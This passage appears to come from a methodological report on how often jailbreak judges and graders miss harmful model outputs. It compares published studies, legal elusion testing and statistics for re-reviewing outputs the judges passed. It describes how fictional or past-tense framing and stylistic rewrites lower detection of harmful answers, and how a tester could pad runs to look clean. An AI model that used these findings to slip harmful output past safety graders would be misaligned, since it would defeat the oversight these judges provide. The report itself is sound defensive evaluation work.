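| JailbreakBench: one overall verdict | 55 of 73 | 0.75 | 30 of 257 |
| StrongREJECT: refusal check, then scores for detail and persuasiveness | 65 of 73 | 0.89 | 15 of 257 |
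| JADES: splits the request into parts and scores the answer to each | 67 of 73 | 0.92 | 10 of 257 |

The structured methods caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms, so they didn't catch more just by flagging more responses. Mu found the same ranking of these three on the other test set, JailbreakQR, which includes refusals.

The same method can also do worse with a different underlying model. *JADES* (2025) reported that its method agreed with people on 98.5% of JailbreakQR, or all but about six of 400 responses. With Mu's choice of model, it agreed on 92.3% and missed about 20 failures. A red team that adopts a published grading method therefore can't assume that it will get the published recall.

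### A grader that never chose "comply"

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) describes a judge that looked reasonably accurate but reported no failures. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine published attack styles and sent the resulting 900 prompts to Google's Gemma 3 12B. Eight graders, following the same instructions, each labelled all 900 responses as a refusal, evasive, compliant or gibberish.

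There were no human labels for the full set, so Bin Safi used one grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the reference. It labelled 128 responses compliant, and the last column shows how many of those each grader also labelled compliant.

| Grader | Refusal | Evasive | Compliant | Agreement with reference | Reference's compliant responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 78.0% | 0 |
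| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 73.7% | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 83.2% | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 87.0% | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 87.7% | 121 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 87.3% | 119 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 84.4% | 117 |

Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference on 78% of responses, even though it never used the compliant label. Agreement was high because 71.6% of the responses were refusals according to the reference, and refusals are easy to recognise. Labelling every response a refusal would have produced almost as much agreement. Qwen3 8B and Claude Opus 5 also had similar agreement with the reference, although Claude matched it on nearly three times as many compliant responses.

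Llama labeled none of the 900 outputs as failures, which a red team would take as a clean result. If the team assumed a perfect judge, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate. The reference labels put the tested model's failure rate at 14.2%.

The last column measures overlap with another model's labels rather than true recall, because the reference isn't ground truth, and Bin Safi does not present it as such. Of the responses the reference labelled evasive, Claude Opus 5 and gpt-oss-120b both labelled the same 35 as compliant. Human re-annotation of a sample also found more compliance than the reference did. Llama 3.1 8B never reported a failure, so its recall is zero under any answer key that contains one.

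### Why stories and history look evasive

Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 of the 128 compliant responses as evasive and the other 32 as refusals. The grading instructions probably contributed to this. The grader is supposed to judge the substance of a response and ignore its form, but the instructions also define an evasive response as one that deflects into fiction, roleplay or an educational overview without actionable detail. Several attack styles produce harmful answers in those forms. A story that contains real instructions resembles the first half of the definition, and a grader that overlooks the condition about actionable detail will call it evasive.

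The misses fit this explanation. In the reference, 15 responses to fictional framing and 63 to historical framing, which puts the request in the past tense, were compliant. Neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Gemma 2 9B kept any of these 78. With the same instructions, gpt-oss-20b kept 11 of the fictional and 62 of the historical ones. Qwen3 8B kept none of the fictional ones but kept 13 of 20 compliant responses to a more direct style of attack.

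Bin Safi did not change the instructions to see whether the misses would disappear, so the explanation is untested. The explanation also can't account for all low recall in small models, because Gao's judges could answer only "yes" or "no" and still missed many failures.

Size alone doesn't predict which graders fail. The two gpt-oss models come from the same release and gave similar results, although one is more than five times as large. Bin Safi notes that graders avoiding the problem were either larger or wrote out some reasoning before answering.

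A red team with a small judge could treat evasive labels as flags too. Gemma 2 9B would then catch 126 of the reference's 128 compliant responses instead of five, and people would have to read 342 of the 900 responses. With the same change, Llama 3.1 8B would catch 96 of the 128, and people would have to read 180 responses. The judges often mislabeled compliant responses as evasive rather than as refusals.

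### Printing the label counts

Bin Safi mainly advises publishing how many times each grader used each label. This takes no extra work and needs no human labels. Anyone who sees 180 responses labeled evasive and none labeled compliant has a reason to read the evasive ones.

If several graders have read the same responses, the comparison can follow a fixed rule:

1. Leave out any grader that agrees with the reference no more often than a grader that always gave the reference's most common label.
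2. Among the rest, find the second-highest count for the label in question. Using the second-highest stops one trigger-happy grader from setting the standard.
3. Flag any grader whose own count is a third of that or less.

For the compliant label, the second-highest count in the table is 164, so the limit is about 55. The rule flags Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. It also flags Mistral 7B, which Bin Safi did not use to design the rule and which kept none of the 128.

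The rule detects only graders that hardly use a label, so it can miss graders with low recall. Llama 3.3 70B passes because it labeled 67 responses compliant, but it found fewer than half of the responses that the reference labeled compliant. The rule also applies only if another grader gives the label to at least 10% of responses. In another set of 900 responses, from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, no grader labeled more than 8.6% compliant, so the rule did not apply, even though Llama 3.1 8B found only two of the reference's 41 compliant responses. Failures are usually even rarer in runs that end in a clean result, so the rule will seldom apply to those runs.

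The label counts are one of eight items that Bin Safi wants published with any jailbreak result:

- the exact grader, how many times it graded each response, and how its votes were combined
- the count for every label
- the full grading instructions, and how much any revision changed the result
- the treatment of responses that neither refuse nor provide anything harmful
- the sampling settings, and how often the grader contradicts itself
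- the source of the harmful requests
- the details of any human labelling, or a statement that there was none
- both the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate

The fourth item can matter a great deal. When asked how to steal card data, some models explained how to protect it. Bin Safi counted such answers as evasive instead of as refusals, which raised Claude Opus 5's non-refusal rate on responses from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two others made after the first labels were in, this decision raised the rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate stayed at about 22%.

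None of the eight items requires human labels, so a team could publish all of them and still have no estimate of recall. Gao also asks for the judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled portion of the same data. Recall is more useful than precision for a clean result, though a run with few failures may not contain enough of them to measure it.

### The same harm in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) showed earlier, in *Know Thy Judge*, that style alone can change a judge's recall. They took 100 human-labelled outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewritten outputs without seeing any judge's verdicts and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had not removed the harm.

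The table shows how many of the 50 harmful outputs each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The HarmBench classifier had a false negative rate of 12% on the original outputs and 36% on the stories. It also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, 7 in 50 compared with 11 in 50 on the originals, so part of the increase in misses may be because it flags fiction less often in general. Lowering its cutoff for stories might catch some of the missed cases.

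Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories than it did in their original form. A red team therefore can't apply the same correction for fiction to every judge. It can test its own judge by rewriting confirmed seeds in several styles and having people check that each version is still harmful. A team that seeded only bulleted lists would estimate the HarmBench classifier's recall at 0.86, but the classifier's recall is 0.64 when the same material is written as stories.

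None of these rewrites was meant to fool the judges. When Gao and Eiras and colleagues deliberately tried to fool judges, some passed every harmful output in the test.

### Attack categories in a scanner

Some red teams use scanners, programs that send a large collection of known attacks to a model and report a success rate for each kind. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied the judges in Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most of these judges are simple rules that search for particular words or patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and also had Grok-4.1 grade the outputs, about 23,000 in total.

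Garak's judge and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of the 25 categories. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97%. In six categories they disagreed on more than half of outputs, so the reported success rate depended mainly on which judge the tester picked.

To estimate which was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, produce reference labels for the 22 categories. Garak's judges matched these labels 72% of the time and Grok 89%. One of the researchers also labelled 200 outputs by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. That check supports the reference labels overall, but 200 outputs spread over 25 categories give little evidence about any one category.

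The best judge differed between categories. On requests for malicious software, Grok matched the reference 95% of the time, while Garak's rules matched it 21% of the time. On attempts to make a model repeat text from its training data, the rules scored 88% and Grok scored 79%. Phi-4 had the lowest overall score of the three language models tested, but it scored 94% on an automated attack called TAP, compared with 75% for Grok. A majority vote of the three models was slightly less accurate than Grok alone.

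These figures are accuracies, which don't show how often a judge misses failures. In a category called "Misleading", Garak's rules matched the reference on only 2% of outputs. The rules may have missed nearly every failure or flagged nearly every safe output, so a red-team report that relied on them could understate or overstate the number of failures. The study shows that a judge's reliability depends on the kind of attack, but it doesn't give red teams a recall figure.

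### Failures that nobody labelled

A human-labelled set can measure recall only if people also read outputs that the judge passed. Wan and colleagues did this in the study described at the start. If they had read only the 33 outputs that the HarmBench classifier flagged, every failure they found would have been a flagged one, and the classifier's recall would have appeared to be 100% instead of 56%.

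Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA level is above some threshold. They therefore learn little about how many men below the threshold have cancers that the test missed.

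Even when researchers check a few of the negatives, ignoring the rest overestimates recall and underestimates specificity, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. If Wan and colleagues had read the 33 flagged outputs and a random 100 of the others, they would have expected to find about two of the 21 missed failures. Their estimate of recall would then have been 27 out of 29, or 93%.

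Statisticians can correct for this by weighting each checked output to account for the unchecked ones it represents, so each missed failure in the sample of 100 would count as about ten. But the corrected recall depends heavily on a handful of outputs. It would be 73% with one missed failure in the sample and 40% with four. The sample would also have about an 11% chance of containing no missed failures, which would make the corrected recall 100%.

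Checking the passed outputs with a weaker test than the flagged ones can make both recall and specificity look too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar case, a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, and researchers used a substitute for the other 74. A red team would run the same risk if people checked the flagged outputs and a second model checked the rest, because the second model might miss the same failures as the judge.

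### What "A Coin Flip for Safety" can measure

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has one of the largest sets of human labels for red-team outputs, but they can't be used to measure what the first judge missed. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The first judge, a version of StrongREJECT trained for the purpose, graded every output, and people labelled only those it had flagged. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of them unsuccessful, so labelling every output would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

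The design suits the researchers' main question, how far false alarms inflate attack success rates. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after they multiplied the rates by the judge's precision. But if StrongREJECT missed real failures, the corrected rates are too low, and the researchers can't estimate by how much from these labels.

The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced sample of these outputs, half harmful and half harmless, and found that they did little better than chance. For example, on responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. These figures don't describe an ordinary red-team run, because StrongREJECT had already removed the refusals it recognised. The harmless half therefore consisted entirely of outputs that had misled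 one judge and might well mislead another. The harmful half contained only failures that one judge had caught, which may be easier for other judges too, so recall on this half could be too high.

The comparison between judges still shows that, on some requests, all four nearly always agreed but were often wrong. When three judges had mislabelled an output, the fourth was much less accurate than usual. Agreement among several judges is therefore weak evidence that an output is safe.

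The counts in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are inconsistent, so anyone who reuses them should check them against the released data first. The paper gives the total as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The larger number matches the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, and also appears in the conference abstract. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The percentages are probably the mistake, since the researchers also write that the number of outputs falls as the harm score rises. If so, about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were real failures. If the counts are swapped instead, about 78% were.

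### Using a recall figure somewhere else

The HarmBench classifier appears in several of these studies, so we can compare its recall on different sets of human-labelled failures.

| Outputs | Failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set (Gao) | about 270 | 0.97 |
| JailbreakBench outputs (Eiras and colleagues) | 50 | 0.88 |
| JailbreakQR (Mu) | about 210 | 0.86 |
| GCG attack on Llama-2 (Wan and colleagues) | 22 | 0.77 |
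| JailbreakBench outputs rewritten as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 50 | 0.64 |
| GCG attack on Llama-3 (Wan and colleagues) | 26 | 0.38 |

For 2,000 clean outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% using the highest of these recall figures and 0.39% using the lowest. The figures differ partly because they use different definitions of failure, such as Wan and colleagues' criterion for fake news. A recall figure therefore applies only to the combination of judge, criteria and kind of material for which it was measured.

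Ordinary confidence limits don't cover this variation. The classifier caught about 263 of 270 failures in Gao's test, which puts the lower limit on its recall at about 0.95. That limit accounts for chance in which failures were sampled, but not for a change in the tested model or harm category.

The attack style can matter even more than this table shows. Bin Safi repeated the grading on 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B. Among those the reference labelled compliant, Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 40 of 45 responses to historical framing but only 2 of 26 to fictional framing. If those shares were true recalls, 2,000 clean outputs would give a bound of 0.17% for historical framing and 1.9% for fictional framing. The tested model also mattered, as the same grader agreed on only 33 of 63 responses to historical framing from Gemma 3 12B.

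Recall measured on a different judge model is the least useful, since recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65 across Gao's three general-purpose models with identical instructions. Even with the same judge, a red team should measure recall again when it changes the grading instructions, the tested model, the attacks or the harm categories. Sixty new seeds would reveal a drop in recall from 0.97 to 0.38.

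A team that has to borrow a recall figure should look for results from the same judge and instructions on similar material, and use the lowest recall it finds. The resulting bound still depends on that recall holding for the new attacks, which may be in a style nobody has tested. The report should therefore state, next to the bound, where the recall figure came from and which model, attacks and harm categories it was measured on.

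## Human re-review of outputs judged safe

A red team that doesn't trust a recall figure taken from elsewhere can have people grade a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. Unlike seeding, this re-review requires no assumption about what the model's failures look like.

If people read m passed outputs and find no failures, the rule of three applies again. With 95% confidence, the failure rate among passed outputs is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, calculate that people must read 59 outputs without finding a failure to support a rate below 5%, 299 for a rate below 1%, and 598 for a rate below 0.5%.

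In a clean run, the same bound applies to the true failure rate. No flag survived review, so any failures must be among the passed outputs, unless reviewers wrongly dismissed real ones. If people read 300 of the 2,000 outputs in the running example and find no failures, the failure rate is at most about 1.0%. This calculation doesn't use the judge's recall, because people did the grading.

The bound is slightly tighter if the claim concerns only the outputs in the log, because each output that people read is one fewer that could be an undetected failure. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement, accounts for this. If people read 300 of the 2,000 outputs and find no failures, the upper bound is 18 failures in the log, or 0.9%. If they read 1,000 and find none, the upper bound is four. A claim about the model's future outputs needs the first formula.

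Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading only the flagged outputs can't put a limit on how many harmful outputs the judge missed, because the flags could be the same whether every passed output was safe or every one was harmful.

They also prove a lower bound on how many outputs a team must read. Suppose a team wants to show that fewer than 20 of 2,000 passed outputs are failures, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, and wants to succeed at least 95% of the time when there are no failures. Any procedure that works regardless of where the failures are must read at least 90 outputs on average. A simple random sample needs about 280. Choosing outputs more cleverly can therefore reduce the reading by a factor of about three at most, unless the team assumes something about where the failures are.

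### Why re-review can't estimate recall in a clean run

Re-review estimates how many failures the judge missed, but recall also depends on how many it caught, which is zero in a clean run. If reviewers find no failures in their sample, the recall estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. If they find one failure in 300 outputs, that scales to about 6.7 failures in the full 2,000, and the estimate is 0/6.7, or zero. A judge with a recall of 0.9 would also get an estimate of zero if it missed the run's only failure and reviewers found it.

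A run with some caught failures allows an estimate, but usually a poor one. Dimm calculates in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that measuring recall to within five percentage points takes about 400 randomly chosen relevant items. If 1% of outputs are failures, people would have to read about 40,000 outputs to find 400 failures.

Smaller samples can be badly misleading. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the problem for legal, patent and medical searches. In one example, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it does not return. Its recall is 25%. An assessor who samples 100 documents from each group will estimate 31% on average. About one time in 20, the sample of unreturned documents contains no relevant ones, and the estimated recall is 100%.

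Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own work a perverse incentive to read less. If the assessor in his example read only 20 of the documents left behind, the chance of a perfect score would rise from about 5% to 54%. A developer that checks its own judge has the same incentive.

Reporting an interval for recall removes most of the incentive to review fewer documents. Suppose the assessor finds 50 relevant documents among the 100 returned ones and none among the 100 others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method combines a lower limit for the first group with an upper limit for the second, and gives a recall of at least 18%. Reporting a range of 18% to 100% is much more honest than reporting 100%. Webber found that the interval then in use, based on a normal approximation, often missed the true recall. He recommends a Bayesian interval whose coverage is accurate on average,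 whereas Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method guarantees coverage.

### Elusion testing in lawsuits

American lawyers have argued over re-review for years. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents, which it usually finds with search terms or software. The documents left behind are called the null set, and the share of them that are relevant is the elusion rate. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the null set.

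In July 2023, Favro, a court-appointed special master, ruled on an elusion test in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL (*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*). Deal Genius had read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. The exact 95% upper confidence limit on that number is about 1,700.

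O2COOL then asked for a search of the null set using two people's names. The search returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search.

The 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample. Deal Genius had read about one document in 246, so its sample would miss any given set of 28 about 89% of the time. Finding 28 relevant documents is also easily consistent with an estimate of 530. But the search does show that a targeted search can take far less work than random reading once people know what to look for. A red team that finds one missed failure should look for others from the same prompt or attack template. It should report those separately, because adding them to the random sample would inflate the estimated rate.

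Favro's other, stronger concern is that the null set apparently included hundreds of thousands of emails outside the scope of the case, which lowered the elusion rate without removing any relevant documents. A red team could do the same by padding a run with crude requests that the model always refuses. If 1,000 passed outputs contain ten failures, adding 9,000 plain refusals cuts the unflagged failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, even though all ten failures remain.

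Recall can also be low when the elusion rate is low. If 1% of all documents in a collection are relevant and the relevant ones that the search missed make up 0.5% of the collection, the search has found only half of the relevant documents.

### Failures that people dismissed

The lawyers mainly dispute which documents to sample. In a common kind of review, software chooses documents for people to read and mark as relevant or irrelevant. The review can miss a relevant document because the software never shows it to anyone or because a reader marks it irrelevant. Some elusion tests sample only the documents that nobody read.

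ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, uses invented figures for five million documents to illustrate the problem.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by readers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by readers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
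| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A team that samples only the last group trusts all the readers' decisions and estimates recall as 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000/605,000, or 37%. The example assumes very careless readers, since 40% of the documents they rejected were relevant. But the article also cites a real comparison from June 2026 by the law firm Redgrave. The review software reported a recall of 100%, because a sample of the unread documents contained nothing relevant. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had treated each document, estimated recall at 64%.

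Courts in two large cases, one involving Uber and the other insulin pricing, rejected validation plans that relied only on an elusion sample and ordered samples from all three groups.

In red teaming, the documents that readers marked irrelevant correspond to flags that reviewers dismissed as false alarms. A sample of outputs that the judge passed contains none of these, so a run could look clean because reviewers dismissed real failures. A second group of reviewers can usually read every dismissed flag, because there are few enough of them.

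### Passing only when nobody finds anything

Some lawyers accept a search only if the elusion sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm shows that, with a sample large enough to reject searches with a recall below 70%, this rule would also reject a search with a recall of 90% about 71% of the time. A search needs a recall above 94% to have a better than even chance of passing.

Dimm considers the test useless for lawyers, who need a way to approve good searches. The objection has less force in red teaming, where a team should want to know about every failure it finds. The danger is that the team will keep sampling until it draws a sample with no failures. If 1% of passed outputs are failures, a random sample of 300 will contain none about 5% of the time. A team that draws up to ten such samples, stopping at the first with no failures, will get one about 40% of the time.

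As with seeds, a team that uses the failures it found to improve the judge needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

### Sampling suspicious outputs more heavily

Most passed outputs in a typical run are plain refusals, and reading hundreds of them at random is slow work. In stratified sampling, the team first divides the passed outputs into groups, or strata, by the judge's score, the harm category or the attack style. It then reads a larger share of the suspicious groups and corrects for this in the arithmetic. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the standard estimator, which for failures is

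estimated failure rate = sum over groups of (N_j / N) × (k_j / n_j)

Here N_j is the number of outputs in group j, N is the total, n_j is the number people read and k_j is the number of failures they find. Because people choose outputs at random within each group, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge's scores separate failures from safe outputs badly, though it is then less precise.

The most common rule for dividing up the reading is Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of the estimate:

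n_j proportional to N_j × √(p_j(1 − p_j))

Testers don't know the failure rate p_j in each group beforehand, so they have to guess it. Suppose they sort the 2,000 passed outputs by judge score and can do 300 readings.

| Judge's score | Outputs | Guessed failure rate | Outputs read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 200 | 10% | 112 | 11 | 19.6 |
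| Middling | 400 | 2% | 105 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Low | 1,400 | 0.1% | 83 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 27 failures, or 1.4%. If the guesses are right, the standard error is about 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.62 if the team had read 15% of every group.

Now suppose people find one failure among the 83 low-scoring outputs they read. Each of those outputs represents 17, so the estimate rises from 27 failures to 44, or 2.2%. That one failure adds more to the estimate than nine failures found just below the cutoff. The team shouldn't discard it as a fluke, since it may be the only sign of a kind of failure that the judge scores as harmless. The team should report the estimate with its interval and read more of the low-scoring group if it can.

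Choi and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a fixed number of labels among groups of outputs. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated thousands of audits with 200 labels each. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when the labels were proportional to group size. Neyman allocation lowered it only to 2.41, even though the simulation used the true variances. About a fifth of the answers were wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures, but it suggests that an equal split is a poor default.

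To replace the guesses with data, Choi and colleagues first read ten outputs from each group and use the results to allocate the rest of the reading. They add half a failure and half a non-failure to each group's pilot count, so a group with no failures in ten gets a provisional rate of 4.5% instead of zero. That rate is far too high for a group of plain refusals, but the error leads to reading more of them, not fewer. The final estimate keeps the pilot count separate and extrapolates only from the second round, because simply pooling the two rounds can introduce bias.

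### Stratifying can weaken a clean bound

The advantage of heavy sampling disappears if people find no failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's upper bound for stratified samples is the sum of separate upper limits for each group, weighted by group size. If all 300 readings in the example were clean, and the 5% error allowance were split evenly between the three groups, the bound on the failure rate would be 4.5%, compared with 1.0% for a simple random sample of the same size.

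Part of the loss comes from splitting the allowance, and the rest comes from having people read only 83 of the 1,400 low-scoring outputs. Even if the whole 5% went to that group, 83 clean readings would still allow a failure rate of up to 3.5% within it, which is 2.5% of the full run. Any strong belief the testers have that low-scoring outputs are safe rests on the judge they are trying to check.

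A team that expects to find failures and wants to estimate how many there are should therefore read a larger share of the outputs in suspicious groups. A team that expects to find none and wants the lowest bound should read from every group in proportion to its size, which gives a bound at least as good as the simple one. It can also read extra suspicious outputs and report them separately.

### Human labels for responses that a grader called evasive

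Bin Safi used stratified re-review in the study of eight graders described earlier. Bin Safi sampled responses from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B according to the reference grader's labels, and four volunteers who didn't know the study's hypotheses labelled the samples. The groups for Gemma were as follows.

| Reference label | Responses | Sampled | Responses each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 644 | 18 | 35.8 |
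| Evasive | 121 | 40 | 3.0 |
| Compliant | 128 | 30 | 4.3 |
| Gibberish | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

After weighting, people judged 27.1% of the Qwen responses to be compliant (95% interval 22.0% to 32.2%), while the reference rate on the same items was 16.5%. For Gemma, the human rate was 28.2% and the reference rate was 14.9%. By these point estimates, the reference caught at most about 61% of the compliant Qwen responses and 53% of the compliant Gemma responses, and it caught that many only if every response it labeled compliant really was.

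For Qwen, nearly all of the difference comes from responses labeled evasive in the reference. Human raters agreed with that label for about half of the 39 they reviewed. For 13, they decided the model had given the attackers what they asked for. Each of those 13 represents about 7.5 responses, so they add about 11 percentage points.

Some of this gap exists because the volunteers and the reference grader used different criteria. The volunteers were asked whether the person got what they wanted, even briefly and even if the information was common knowledge. The grader had to decide whether the response was actionable and specific. A response with one commonplace tip could meet the volunteers' criterion but not the grader's, so they could disagree without either being wrong.

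The Gemma estimate of 28.2% depends heavily on a few refusals. The reference's compliant responses can contribute at most 14.9 percentage points, and the evasive labels that people rejected can add about 8 more, which still falls well short of the estimate. The published weights therefore imply that people judged at least two of the 17 rated refusals to be compliant, and those two add about 8 points. This is why the interval for Gemma, 18.8% to 40.8%, is twice as wide as the one for Qwen.

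The Qwen interval is probably too narrow. Judging from the totals, people appear to have found no compliant responses among the 18 refusals they read. Bin Safi calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the labels within each group, and resampling 18 safe labels always gives a failure rate of zero. But finding no failures in 18 responses is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%, or about 65 of the 425 responses labeled as refusals in the reference.

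### Reviewers miss failures too

All the bounds so far assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they catch only a share h of failures, the bound must be divided by h. With 300 clean readings and an h of 0.8, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the corrected bound holds as long as reviewers have at least probability h of recognising each failure. False alarms only make the bound more conservative.

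Testers can measure h by mixing unmarked seeds into the outputs for re-review. If the reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeds, the lower limit on h is again about 0.68. With the error allowance split evenly as before, the bound from 300 clean readings becomes 1.8%. As with the judge, seeds that are too easy to recognise will make the estimate of h too high and the bound too low.

Reviewers may also do worse when almost everything they read is safe. Dimm warns that reviewers tend to mark relevant documents irrelevant when nearly all the other documents are irrelevant, much as inspectors miss rare targets. A single borderline call can also turn a failed test into a passed one. Dimm proposes sampling from the whole collection, so that any change in the reviewers' standards affects the found and missed documents alike. A red team can do something similar by shuffling flagged outputs and seeds in with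 the passed ones, so that reviewers can't assume an output is safe because the judge passed it.

Bin Safi told the volunteers that some kinds of reply were deliberately more common than usual, and asked them to judge each reply on its own. Two people labelled some of the same replies, and agreed on 85% of those from Qwen and 79% of those from Gemma. These agreement rates can reveal unclear instructions, but they don't measure h, because two people can miss the same failure. Bin Safi also stopped using an earlier round of 100 labels after the notes showed that some replies didn't clearly fit any category.

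Choi and colleagues give a correction that also accounts for reviewers' false alarms. It is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to human reviewers instead of the judge, so its variance grows in the same way when reviewers are poor at telling failures from safe outputs. Reading more outputs doesn't remove the uncertainty about the reviewers' accuracy.

### Failures that come to light later

Sometimes a missed failure turns up without a planned re-review, for example when a user reports it or a researcher browses the logs. These failures aren't a random sample, so they can't show how many others remain. They can still limit how good the judge was. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work this out for social media platforms, where software removes posts that break the rules and users report some of those it missed. The authors work at Meta, and their paper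 is purely theoretical. Their ceiling is

recall ≤ T / (T + C)

where T is the number of violations caught and C is the number of misses confirmed later. If a platform removed a million posts and later confirmed 140,000 misses, its recall was at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. If users had reported more of the missed posts, the ceiling would have been lower. Unrepresentative reports can make the ceiling too generous but never too strict.

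The ceiling depends on accurate counts. T has to include violations caught by every system that covers the same material, and it must be an upper limit if its exact value is unknown. If some of the supposed misses weren't violations, C has to be reduced accordingly.

In a clean red-team run, T is zero, so a single confirmed miss brings the recall for that run down to zero. The judge's long-run recall could still be high, since even a good judge sometimes misses a lone failure. If its misses are independent, a judge with recall r has at most a (1 − r)^k chance of missing all the failures in a run with k or more of them. At 95% confidence, k confirmed misses in a clean run therefore put the judge's recall below

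1 − 0.05^(1/k)

One miss gives a ceiling of 0.95 on recall, five give 0.45 and ten give 0.26. How the misses were found doesn't affect the ceiling, because in a clean run the judge missed every failure. If it missed them all for the same reason, though, k misses count as fewer than k independent ones.

The absence of later reports is very weak evidence that the judge missed no failures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that platforms distinguish a check that found no contradiction from one that could never have found any, and decide in advance how to tell them apart. If nobody outside the red team can see the logs, a lack of reported misses belongs in the second category.

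### Two checks that miss the same failures

The overlap between two separate checks, which the two-team method described earlier uses to estimate recall, also gives an estimate of the total number of failures. Ecologists call this capture-recapture and use it to count animals. The estimate is

total failures = (found by the judge × found by people) / found by both

The formula gives 0/0 in a clean run, where the judge finds no failures. The estimate is also unstable when there are few failures. If the judge and the human reviewers each find ten, the estimated total is 100 failures when they have one in common and 50 when they have two.

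Agarwal and colleagues reject using the method for content moderation because it requires the two checks to be independent and every error to be equally easy to find. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to be appealed. Audits and appeals therefore catch the same errors more often than they would by chance, so the method underestimates the total number of errors.

The error can be large. In the earlier example, where the judge and the readers each catch only a tenth of the disguised failures, capture-recapture would estimate fewer than 400 failures when there are 1,000. A random sample of the passed outputs doesn't depend on the overlap and would contain disguised failures in proportion to their number, although the readers would still recognise only one in ten of them.

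## Planted targets and rare targets in human inspection

People confirm the judge's flags and re-review the outputs it passed, so their own misses affect both steps. Most of what psychologists know about such misses comes from studies of people searching luggage X-rays for weapons or mammograms for tumours. Real targets are rare in both jobs, and researchers and employers have tested inspectors by planting extra ones.

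### Fictional weapons in real luggage

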